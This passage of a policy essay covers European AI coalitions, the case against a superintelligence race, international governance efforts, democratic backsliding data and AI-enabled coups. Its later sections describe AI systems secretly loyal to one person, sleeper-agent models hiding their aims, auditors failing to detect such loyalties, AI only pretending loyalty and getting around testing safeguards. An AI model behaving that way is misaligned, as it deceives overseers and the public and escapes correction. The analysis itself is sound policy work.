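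European companies are also working together. At the same Paris summit, eight of them, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, promised joint projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" but to speed up (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). Two days earlier, the EU's envoy for industrial AI had warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, and had called for simpler rules and more investment (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

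These efforts fit better with the goal Brookings proposed in September of preserving some freedom of choice without trying to match the United States or China in every part of AI. Private funders now support research on how to do this. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million in grants, including for work on building leverage and using it to make AI safer.

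EFAI could still become useful if its members learn to bargain together. It includes the Netherlands, whose lithography machines are Europe's strongest source of leverage, but not Japan or South Korea, which supply materials and memory. A threat to withhold supplies would be much stronger with those two countries, but Leicht thinks they are among the governments least likely to risk a break with Washington.

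## The case against a race by any bloc

The plans for building alone, in a coalition or under joint control all assume that a friendly government should build the most capable AI first. Some critics reject this because they think a race to superintelligence would be disastrous with or without allies. They think the United States should seek an agreement with its main rival, China.

### How the winner could lose

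In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most careful version of this argument. They argue that two assumptions held by people who want to race make racing self-defeating, but they don't predict that superintelligence is coming. One assumption is that the first state with superintelligence could defeat any other military. This would require a leap too sudden for rivals to match and a way to stop nuclear powers from retaliating. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

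If both are true, the first danger is war. Chinese leaders who expected an American project to make their nuclear weapons useless would have good reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it finished. They might hope that a limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, wouldn't lead to all-out war.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres would be enormous, and spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could slow down for safety. Better security wouldn't solve the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead shrinks, and if they can't, China has more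 reason to attack.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but an AI that could overwhelm every army could also overwhelm its builder's army. The sudden leap that would give the AI this power would also leave very little time to work out how to control it.

The last danger is that the people who control the AI could use it against their fellow citizens, for example in a coup. A few people in a company, a government project or the security services would control a system that could dominate other countries. To guard against this, the AI would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. A hurried, secret project would have little time to work out those principles and would give voters no say in them.

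This argument should worry people who expect superintelligence to bring military dominance. It has less force for anyone who, like Fearon, doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

### What allies would change

Katzke and Futerman note that the United States would be best placed to build superintelligence "in collaboration with allies", but their argument treats the United States and its allies as a single competitor. Adding allies would affect the three dangers differently.

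Forming a coalition would do little to prevent a war, because China would face the same threat from a coalition as from the United States alone. Attacking data centres in several countries would be harder and would make more enemies, which might deter China. But a coalition that also cut off China's supply of chips might convince Chinese leaders that they had to act early. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would offer China a share of the benefits, but China would have to trust the coalition to keep its promise once it was unbeatable.

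Building advanced AI together could make loss of control somewhat less likely, because allies would have less reason to race one another and might gain the longer lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety research. But nobody knows how long that research would take.

The danger of an American autocrat depends most on the kind of coalition. Amodei's coalition would hardly change it, because the best models would stay under American control, but joint control could reduce it. That is a good reason for anyone who mainly fears this danger to prefer joint control, though fear of war with China gives little reason to prefer any of these plans.

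### How much trust an agreement needs

Supporters of racing often reply that China would cheat on any agreement. They may be assuming a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back, but only if the other does too. In their example, a state gets 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. (Their table prints each pair of scores in the reverse of the usual order. Read the usual way, it would contradict their text.)

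Let *p* be the chance that the rival is holding back. Holding back is worth 10*p* points on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even quite unreliable inspections could support an agreement. But the numbers are illustrative, and changing them can move this threshold a lot.

| Points for racing alone | Points if only the rival races | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
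|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | More than 11% |
| 9 | 0 | More than 50% |
| 2 | −10 | More than 58% |
| 11 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good winning would be. Aschenbrenner expects a victorious United States to remain free, so he would give winning a high score. Katzke and Futerman give it a low score because they think the winner could easily lose its democracy or control of its AI. The third row is probably closer to how many American officials see the problem, since they regard a Chinese victory as a catastrophe. They would want much better inspections before agreeing to stop.

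Such inspections are difficult to design. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this probably rules out a treaty on AI in general, which armies and businesses use for all kinds of work. But they think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can detect. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide further evidence.

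This seems too optimistic. Most of China's AI chips are missing from Epoch AI's data on known clusters, so a lot of computing power can evidently stay out of public view, though intelligence agencies surely know more than the public does. Satellites also can't show whether a data centre is training a commercial chatbot or a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman admit that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

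### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark's objection would apply even if China could be trusted. *The Hopium Wars* argues that in a race to AGI, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides would lose, because researchers are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it. Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI" instead, which people can control and which helps with specific tasks such as designing medicines. Regulators would forbid AGI until its developers could show that the risk was below a numerical limit, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors already must. He expects countries to adopt these rules to protect themselves, after which the United States and China could press everyone else to follow.

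If Tegmark is right, it hardly matters whether a democracy, a coalition or a dictatorship builds AGI first, because none of them could control it. A country would gain nothing by winning the race, so it wouldn't need to trust China before stopping.

Few governments are so certain, though. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cared only about national survival would build it, despite a 10% risk to all of humanity. To prevent this, an agreement would have to bring the estimated chance of China building one below 10%.

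One reader replied to Tegmark that the key question is whether loss of control is more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. There is some evidence that control is already difficult. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, September 2026), backed by leaders of 21 countries, warned that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards. This supports stricter testing but is weak evidence that controlling AGI is impossible.

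### A closed club

Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, raised two objections to Amodei's June essay. The first is that inspectors need to verify what is happening in rival countries as well as friendly ones, because a biological weapon designed with AI could kill people everywhere. The second is about legitimacy, since governments are less likely to follow rules they had no part in writing. Many developing countries have weak hospitals and cyberdefences, but Ryan finds that they appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of the coalition's benefits.

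Ryan models his proposal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cover rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI, with the most exposed countries playing a central role in setting standards. A body with wider membership than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

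The nuclear example supports part of this argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has very broad membership, but it recognises five countries as nuclear powers, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. It has also coexisted with military alliances such as NATO. Democracies could similarly form an AI coalition and still accept outside inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in Germany and Japan, both stable democracies, so inspections would already be under way if either government turned authoritarian. An AI coalition that inspected only outsiders would lack this protection.

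### Good democracies and bad autocracies

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* rejects the idea of a contest between good democracies and bad autocracies. It argues that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries should ask whether that government is likely to attack them. By that test, the article considers the United States more dangerous than China, citing American wars and interventions from Vietnam to Venezuela. It compares Amodei's "entente" with the alliances that helped turn a local conflict into the First World War. It also cites the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, its rival sees this as preparation for an attack, and both end up less safe.

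The article is right that democracies can be aggressive. Whether a country is a democracy today is also a poor guide to how its government will behave in ten years, which is a serious problem for any coalition that relies on the label. But the article ignores China's threats against Taiwan and separates domestic from foreign behaviour too sharply. A government with a decisive strategic advantage could rule foreigners as it rules its own people, so foreigners have good reason to care whether it respects courts and elections. This applies to a future American autocrat as much as to the Chinese Communist Party.

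### A bloc or a universal body

People who favour a coalition can reply that a universal body would give authoritarian governments a share of control. How much this matters depends on what the body does. If all United Nations members built superintelligence together, authoritarian governments would help decide whose orders it followed, which would be terrible for democracies. Authoritarian governments would gain much less from a body that only tested models and inspected data centres, though they might still place spies among the inspectors or vote to restrict a model because it helped people avoid censorship.

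A universal body might also be unable to agree on anything. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, China and Russia, can veto its resolutions. Ryan concedes that a decade of talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. The United States rejected the draft, however, so a bloc of democracies that avoided a Chinese or Russian veto would still face the possibility of an American one.

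Ryan thinks this failure is a reason to start work on verification early. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. This is plausible for companies that open their records to auditors, but finding a secret military project in a country that doesn't want inspectors is much harder.

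| | Bloc of democracies | Universal body that tests and inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Can it inspect China? | No | Only if China agrees |
| What do authoritarian states gain? | Little, unless a member turns authoritarian | Votes on the rules and perhaps some secrets |
| How quickly could it start? | Fairly quickly, if the United States wants it | Probably slowly |
| What if a member turns authoritarian? | The others must decide whether to expel it | It stays, under the same rules as before |

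The last row shows an advantage of a universal body that its supporters could emphasize more. An agreement that doesn't depend on its members being democracies can survive if one of them turns authoritarian. It might keep that country's AI within agreed limits, although it would do little for the people living under the new regime.

### Where wider efforts stand

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, includes more than democracies but is far from universal. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Bahrain is an authoritarian monarchy. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United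 States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did join the discussions.

Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom soon signed too, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed.

The signatories promise to develop common ways of evaluating frontier models, share information about serious incidents and give whistleblowers safe reporting channels. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their own models, including during training. But the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. The declaration also gives other governments no way to shut down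 a model if its developer refuses or the developer's government intervenes.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and help for countries that can't afford them. allAfrica (2026) adds that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI, which supports Guterres's claim that the UN has the legitimacy to lead. But he said that the ability to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries, presumably the United States and China. A framework without them would miss most of the danger. Guterres leaves office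 at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them to join.

The US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

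Katzke and Futerman's argument depends mainly on these two governments trusting each other, so even a vague agreement may be a useful start. But a deal could reduce the risk of war while leaving each government free to use AI against its own citizens. It would also give Canadians, Germans and Japanese no say over what either country builds.

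## How likely a democracy is to turn authoritarian

History suggests that a rich, long-established democracy has roughly a 1% to 10% chance of turning authoritarian within ten years. The low figure comes from wealthy democracies after 1950, and the high one from the recent fall in the number of democracies worldwide. The risk is probably higher for a country whose institutions are already weakening, which experts think is true of the United States.

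### How researchers measure democracy

The most detailed ratings come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), an international research project. Its experts, usually five or more per question, score hundreds of features of each country's politics, such as press censorship and whether officials follow the rules. V-Dem combines their scores into indices from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers voting, elections, and freedom of speech and association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds the rule of law, civil liberties, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the government.

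*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to sort countries into four types. A liberal democracy has free and fair elections and strong limits on its government, while an electoral democracy has such elections but weaker limits. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall short of being free and fair. A closed autocracy doesn't let voters choose their government in multiparty elections. Under this scheme, a country turns authoritarian when it drops from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy.

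Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) also rates countries, giving each up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Several times a year, Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks experts and the public to rate American democracy from 0 to 100.

### Where the United States and its likely partners stand

The table shows the ratings for the end of 2025. "Borderline" means the country could belong to the other type of democracy, given the uncertainty in its scores.

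| Country | Liberal Democracy Index | World rank | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 9 | Liberal democracy, borderline |
| Germany | 0.78 | 15 | Liberal democracy |
| Netherlands | 0.77 | 18 | Liberal democracy |
| South Korea | 0.74 | 22 | Liberal democracy |
| Canada | 0.74 | 23 | Electoral democracy, borderline |
| Japan | 0.73 | 24 | Liberal democracy |
| Britain | 0.69 | 30 | Electoral democracy, borderline |
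| United States | 0.57 | 51 | Electoral democracy, borderline |

Small differences in these scores mean little. Canada has the same score as South Korea but belongs to a different type, and it shares a type with the United States, whose score differs from Canada's by 0.17. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the dividing lines between types arbitrary. A treaty that suspended any member below such a line could suspend one country and keep another that was nearly identical.

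The fall in the American score is much harder to dismiss. The score dropped from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in US history. V-Dem estimates about a 68% chance that the true 2025 value is between 0.51 and 0.62, and even 0.62 is well below the 2024 score. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 show a bigger drop from the year before. Hungary's score took over four years to fall as far under Viktor Orbán.

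Most of the American decline is in freedom of expression and limits on the president. Nord and colleagues report that the index for Congress's power to restrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the one for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The ratings for elections didn't change, because V-Dem updates them only in election years and the 2024 election was free and fair. V-Dem's next dataset should cover the November 2026 midterms, which will be a much better test of whether American voters can still remove their leaders.

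Freedom House recorded a much smaller fall, from 84 to 81 out of 100, and still rates the United States as Free. It says only one other Free country lost as many points in 2025. Among the likely partners, it gives France 89 and Germany 95, while Taiwan News reports a score of 96 for Japan. The American decline began long before 2025. The United States has lost 12 points over 20 years, compared with an average of 4 in the European Union, according to Democracy Without Borders.

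The two ratings differ so much partly because they emphasize different things. The Liberal Democracy Index gives a lot of weight to checks on the executive, where the American decline is concentrated. Freedom House spreads its points more widely over elections, parties, courts and personal freedoms. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the Economist Intelligence Unit also lowered its American score, so all the main ratings show a decline.

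More recent surveys suggest a partial recovery. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, the average expert rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then rose to 60 by July 2026. The rating is still well below its November 2024 level, but the rise is evidence against the decline of early 2025 continuing at the same pace.

Some scholars think the United States has already turned authoritarian. Nord and colleagues still rate it a democracy, but they cite the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky, who describes the American system as a type of authoritarianism. Since specialists disagree even when the evidence is public, allied governments are unlikely to agree quickly either.

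### Are the experts too pessimistic?

All these ratings rely on judgement, and Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts may have become gloomier or stricter over time. They looked at facts that need little interpretation, such as how often governments lose elections and by how much, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They accepted that leaders might be weakening democracy in ways that only experts would notice, but thought the existing evidence didn't establish this.

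V-Dem researchers replied that election results leave out much of what matters, because a government can harass journalists for years before it loses or rigs an election. They also found little sign that their experts had become harsher. Using several experts for each question limits the effect of one eccentric rater, but it wouldn't correct pessimism that they all shared.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems. In their own commentary, the V-Dem investigators find that average election quality has barely changed over the past decade in countries that still hold elections. The decline is mainly in freedom of expression and association, which Little and Meng's indicators largely leave out. The investigators also think the main report overstates the global decline. Between 2024 and 2025, the Liberal Democracy Index changed by a statistically significant amount in only four of 179 countries.

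Political bias is a more specific worry for ratings of the United States, since American academics lean left and the president is Republican. Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) reports that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of American democracy was the widest since the surveys began in 2017. The experts in that survey placed the United States closer to Israel and Mexico than to Britain and Canada. V-Dem's index also puts Israel close to the United States, at 0.59, but Mexico scores only 0.22. The experts expected American democracy to decline further by 2027, but their average rating had risen by six points by July 2026. They may have been too pessimistic, although the rating could still fall before 2027.

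Bias may exaggerate the size of the American decline, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Dartmouth's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit a 10-Year Low* (2026) describes a survey of federal judges, elite lawyers and law professors, conducted in February and March. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who co-directs Bright Line Watch, said that experts "across the political spectrum" saw important threats. Some of the evidence also needs little interpretation, such as President Trump's firing in 2025 of independent inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse, at at least 17 agencies.

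### How often democracies break down

Older research suggests that democracy is unlikely to break down in rich countries. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They counted a country as a democracy if it chose its government and legislature in contested elections, and counted a breakdown when it stopped doing so. Democracies with an average income above $6,055 a year, in 1985 dollars, lasted a combined 736 years without a breakdown. Of 69 poorer democracies, 39 collapsed. All eight countries in the table are now far above that income level.

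Later studies mostly agreed. Daniel Treisman's *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) found that the share of countries that were democracies was still close to its peak and the rate of backsliding wasn't historically unusual. He estimated that the risk of breakdown in a democracy as rich and old as the United States was extremely low. Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao argued in *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) that backsliding often stops short of breakdown, especially in wealthy countries. All of this research predates Trump's second term.

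Nord and colleagues reach the much more alarming conclusion that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. They count 44 countries that are currently becoming less democratic. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 have since become autocracies.

This conclusion is too strong, because the sample includes only declines that are still going on. Poland and Brazil, for example, are no longer on the list because they recovered. According to the same report, about 70% of declines in the current worldwide wave, which began around 25 years ago, have eventually reversed. But that figure includes autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed, as well as some democracies that broke down before they recovered.

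The reassuring and alarming studies also define failure differently. V-Dem rates Hungary as an electoral autocracy from 2018 onward, although Hungary's income is far above Przeworski and Limongi's threshold. Under Przeworski and Limongi's definition, a country remains a democracy as long as the opposition can win an election and take office, however unfair the campaign. Measures of breakdown therefore tend to miss slow erosion until very late. A partner in an AI project would need to worry about erosion much earlier, since a government that its legislature and courts can no longer restrain could misuse AI well before it cancels an election.

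Przeworski and Limongi's data also cover an earlier period, ending in 1990, when the usual threat to democracy was a military coup. Rich countries had very few of those. Elected leaders who gradually weaken the checks on their own power are now a more common threat. Wealth may protect against this too, but there is less historical evidence for it.

### The risk over the life of a project

Even a low yearly risk adds up over a long project. If *p* is the chance that a country turns authoritarian in any one year, the chance that it does so within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

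None of Przeworski and Limongi's rich democracies failed during those 736 years. For a low value of *p*, it is safer to assume one failure, because zero would treat breakdown in a rich country as impossible. One failure in 736 years gives a yearly risk of about 0.14%.

A high estimate is a net loss of about 1% of democracies a year, based on Nord and colleagues' report that their number fell from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025. This rate is too high for Germany or Japan because the count includes many poor and young democracies. But it also subtracts new democracies from the losses, so the true rate of breakdown was higher.

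The number of liberal democracies fell faster, from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, or about 2.3% a year. Most of the countries that lost this status remained democracies, so this rate is a rough measure of serious erosion. The table applies all three rates to the four years of Leicht's plan for a frontier project, to a decade, and to the 19 years until 2045, the latest date for permanent terms in Forethought's draft treaty.

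| Yearly rate | 4 years | 10 years | 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14%: breakdown, rich democracies | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 1%: breakdown, all democracies | 3.9% | 9.6% | 17.4% |
| 2.3%: loss of liberal democracy | 8.9% | 20.8% | 35.7% |

The illustrative 10% risk for each member used earlier is therefore about right for a ten-year project at the high rate of breakdown. It is probably too high for a stable partner such as the Netherlands. It may be too low for the United States, because the formula assumes the same risk every year, while a country already in decline faces a higher risk. If about 30% of declines never reverse, a 10% chance of breakdown doesn't look extreme for a country that has declined so fast.

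These rates also come from a world without very powerful AI. Such AI could make it easier for a leader to seize power, so a short project that ended in superintelligence could be riskier than its length suggests.

### South Korea: an attempt that failed in hours

South Korea is a rich democracy whose memory chips make it a likely partner. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. His military command banned political activity, including by the National Assembly, and placed the media under its control. Soldiers entered the Assembly building, but 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and voters elected an opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, in June.

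South Korea's democratic institutions worked very well, and V-Dem recorded a significant improvement in the country's score in 2025. But the attempt failed partly because many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders reluctantly, as the Constitutional Court acknowledged in its ruling. A few hundred more determined troops might have kept the lawmakers out.

South Korea also shows why breakdown rates can understate the danger to an AI project. It remained a democracy by V-Dem's standards, so it counts as a success in the statistics. But during the six hours of martial law, its partners couldn't have known who would control the country's data centres or cast its vote in the project the next day. They would have needed a rule for suspending a member's access within minutes and restoring it afterwards.

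### Poland: eight years of erosion

Poland is a founding member of the new European AI lab, EFAI. Its democracy began to decline in 2015 under the Law and Justice party, which weakened the independence of the courts and turned public television into a government mouthpiece. By 2022 Poland's score on the Liberal Democracy Index had fallen to about 0.41, well below the American score for 2025. The opposition could still win an election, however, and in 2023 voters replaced Law and Justice with a broad coalition led by Donald Tusk. Poland's score is now 0.64.

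This is encouraging for the United States, though Poland's recovery is incomplete. Nord and colleagues report that the new government has struggled to undo some of its predecessor's actions, and Poland's score remains below its 2015 level. They also find that most recoveries begin around the end of the first electoral cycle, while Poland's took two cycles to begin.

Poland would have been a much more awkward partner than South Korea. Its government eroded democracy for eight years, twice as long as Leicht's whole project would last, and never crossed a line that would clearly have justified expelling Poland. Its partners could have acted in 2016 and perhaps punished a country that was going to recover by itself, or waited for proof and shared their technology with that government for years.

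### Would voters accept an autocrat?

Forethought cites a figure of 64% support across 24 countries for rule by a strong leader or the military, which almost certainly comes from a spring 2023 Pew Research Center survey. Pew's own summary gives much lower figures. In the median country, 26% approved of a strong leader who could ignore parliament and the courts, and 15% approved of military rule.

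The difference probably comes from how Forethought combines the figures. It counts anyone who approved of either system and seems to weight each country by population. India, where support for both systems was very high, has about two-fifths of the 24 countries' combined population. The 64% is therefore a reasonable estimate of opinion across that whole population, but a poor guide to opinion in a typical democracy.

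The more relevant figure here is the 31% of people in likely member countries of a joint project who like the idea of at least one kind of authoritarian rule. A would-be autocrat could win an election with their votes and those of some swing voters who cared more about prices or immigration.

Answers to such questions are still weak evidence about what people would do in a crisis, because respondents may imagine an effective leader they agree with rather than one who jails their friends. About seven in ten Americans are unhappy with how their democracy is working, according to Pew Research Center, but many of them may want more democracy rather than authoritarian rule.

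### Do democracies fail together?

The earlier figure of 1 in 100,000 for the chance that all five members of a coalition turn authoritarian was calculated as if their risks were independent. Even a 1% chance of a shared shock that turned all five authoritarian would make that outcome 1,000 times more likely.

Democratic decline comes in waves. The number of countries in decline rose from 12 in 2005 to a record 50 in 2021, and was 44 in 2025. This year Nord and colleagues added Italy, Britain and the United States to their list, which together have more than half the population of Western Europe and North America. Two of the nine founders in Forethought's plan are already in decline by this measure.

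Democracies can decline at the same time for different reasons. Nord and colleagues date the start of the British decline to 2020 and attribute it mostly to less freedom of expression and of the media, while the American decline began in 2024 and mainly involves the presidency. But South Korea improved in the year the American score fell sharply, and Poland has been recovering since 2023. V-Dem stresses that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015.

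The clearest case of democracies failing together was in 1940, when Germany occupied the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Belgium and much of France. Several democracies fell within months, although their own voters and politicians hadn't abandoned democracy. The Netherlands had the largest one-year drop in democracy in V-Dem's records. An authoritarian government with a decisive strategic advantage in AI might be able to do something similar. The members' risks would then be closely linked, because one country turning authoritarian could cause the others to fall.

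Weaker links between countries could matter too. An authoritarian American government could fund sympathetic parties abroad or threaten allies that protected its critics. Five of Forethought's nine founders are English-speaking countries that share much of their media and political debate, so they may be more exposed to the same movements than unrelated countries. The other four, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, probably add more protection for this reason, but Japan, South Korea and Germany also depend on the American military. A coalition of nine is still much less likely to fail completely than any one member, though the advantage is far smaller than a calculation that treats the countries' risks as independent suggests.

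## What advanced AI adds to a leader's power to seize control

The historical rates of democratic breakdown come from a time when a leader needed thousands of people to help seize power. Soldiers had to occupy buildings, officials had to carry out orders, and most other people had to keep working, and any of them could refuse. In 2024, many South Korean soldiers were reluctant to enforce martial law, which gave lawmakers time to vote it down. Robots might have carried out the same orders without that delay.

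In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine *AI-enabled coups*, in which a small group seizes power by using AI to replace the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. They consider AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, able to outperform top experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They think that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such AI, if each copy needed only about as much computation as a human brain.

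A coup that needs fewer people is less likely to be stopped by one of them. Suppose each person a plotter needs has a 1% chance of stopping the coup, for example by warning the legislature in time. If the plot needs 500 people, the chance that none of them stops it is about 0.7% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If it needs only 10, the chance is about 90%. This calculation assumes that people act independently, but real soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010 despite needing many people. Some of those coups needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out of the way. A leader might therefore need to automate only part of an army.

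### AI that openly obeys one person

Lawful authority gives an elected leader a big advantage over other plotters. An American president commands the armed forces, so a president's demand that military AI obey presidential orders would sound reasonable. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis. Its developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

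The same could happen in the civil service. A popular president might replace officials with AI that prioritizes the president's instructions and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials can now stall, resign or talk to journalists, but the AI would not. AI would also let the government use legal powers that many governments rarely use because they lack the staff. A president with cheap AI could, for example, investigate every critic's taxes without a new law. The danger would be greatest in bodies that are supposed to check the president, such as electoral commissions.

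Nobody has fully worked out what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. If the AI refuses orders too readily, the armed forces can't rely on it in a war. If it nearly always accepts the president's view, it will help with a coup as long as the president's lawyers have prepared a good argument, perhaps with another AI's help.

### Hidden loyalties

AI systems could also appear to serve the public while secretly working for one person. The head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. A chief executive whose AI systems already do most of the research could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation could do the same to its successors. The army might eventually buy drones designed by these systems, and its tests might not detect the hidden loyalty.

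This would be harder for an elected leader, who would usually need help from inside a company, but easier if the government ran a single national project. The country's leader could also be the victim. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, the head of an American national project makes all military AI secretly loyal to himself, then has combat robots surround the White House.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to detect, and thought it would be very hard to give a well-known model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. Detection will improve along with deception, but their main worry is that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or may not see enough of the model and its training data.

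### Keeping the best AI for a few people

A leader could gain a similar advantage by having much better AI than anyone else. Restricting access to dangerous systems is often justified. In June, the US government briefly limited Mythos 5 to a fairly wide group of selected American companies and agencies. But a president could give the same security reasons for limiting a much more powerful system to a few advisers.

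Davidson and colleagues describe how an elected leader might use advanced AI to seize control. In their scenario, the leader puts all frontier AI under a new agency and takes personal control of its best systems. The systems help the ruling party win landslides with targeted messages, find weak points in the constitution, and choose which opponents to sue. The systems then carry out a cyberattack that the government blames on a foreign country, and the leader uses the attack to claim emergency powers. A leader with a large advantage in hacking might also take over the army's robots, disabling some and commanding the rest.

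Most of the steps before the cyberattack would look like ordinary politics. A party can win a landslide because voters like it, and a government can have good reasons to sue people. Allies that watched for soldiers in the streets would probably notice the takeover very late.

### Why a turn might be permanent

Autocrats today need generals, police chiefs and party officials, any of whom may turn against them. A ruler with loyal AI could replace even the people who had helped with the coup. The cheap surveillance Amodei fears could find opponents before they organised. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the work. The government might also get most of its revenue from AI companies, as some oil states get theirs from oil, and so have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

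A dictator's death or old age often gives people a chance to change the regime, because the likely successors fight one another. Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove this chance by continuing to pursue the ruler's goals far into the future. For example, a ruler could order automated forces to protect a chosen heir.

AI could plausibly keep a ruler in power permanently, but this depends on the AI working as intended for decades. If the same few systems designed most of an army's robots, the robots might share a flaw that let a rival take over many of them at once. The AI might also only be pretending to be loyal, and the ruler would then eventually lose power to it. Other countries could intervene unless the ruler had a decisive strategic advantage. Even if the regime fell after 40 years, it would still be a disaster for the people who lived under it.

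### Slow adoption, rivals and other institutions

One reason for doubt is that armies and governments may adopt AI slowly. Commanders will be cautious about weapons that choose their own targets, and robots that can replace soldiers need factories as well as software. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But robots would still need a lot of technical progress before they could do everything a soldier does.

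Slow adoption gives democracies time to prepare, but it protects them mainly against a robot army. A president who used AI to plan campaigns and prosecutions wouldn't need robots. War, or the fear of it, could also push a cautious army to automate quickly.

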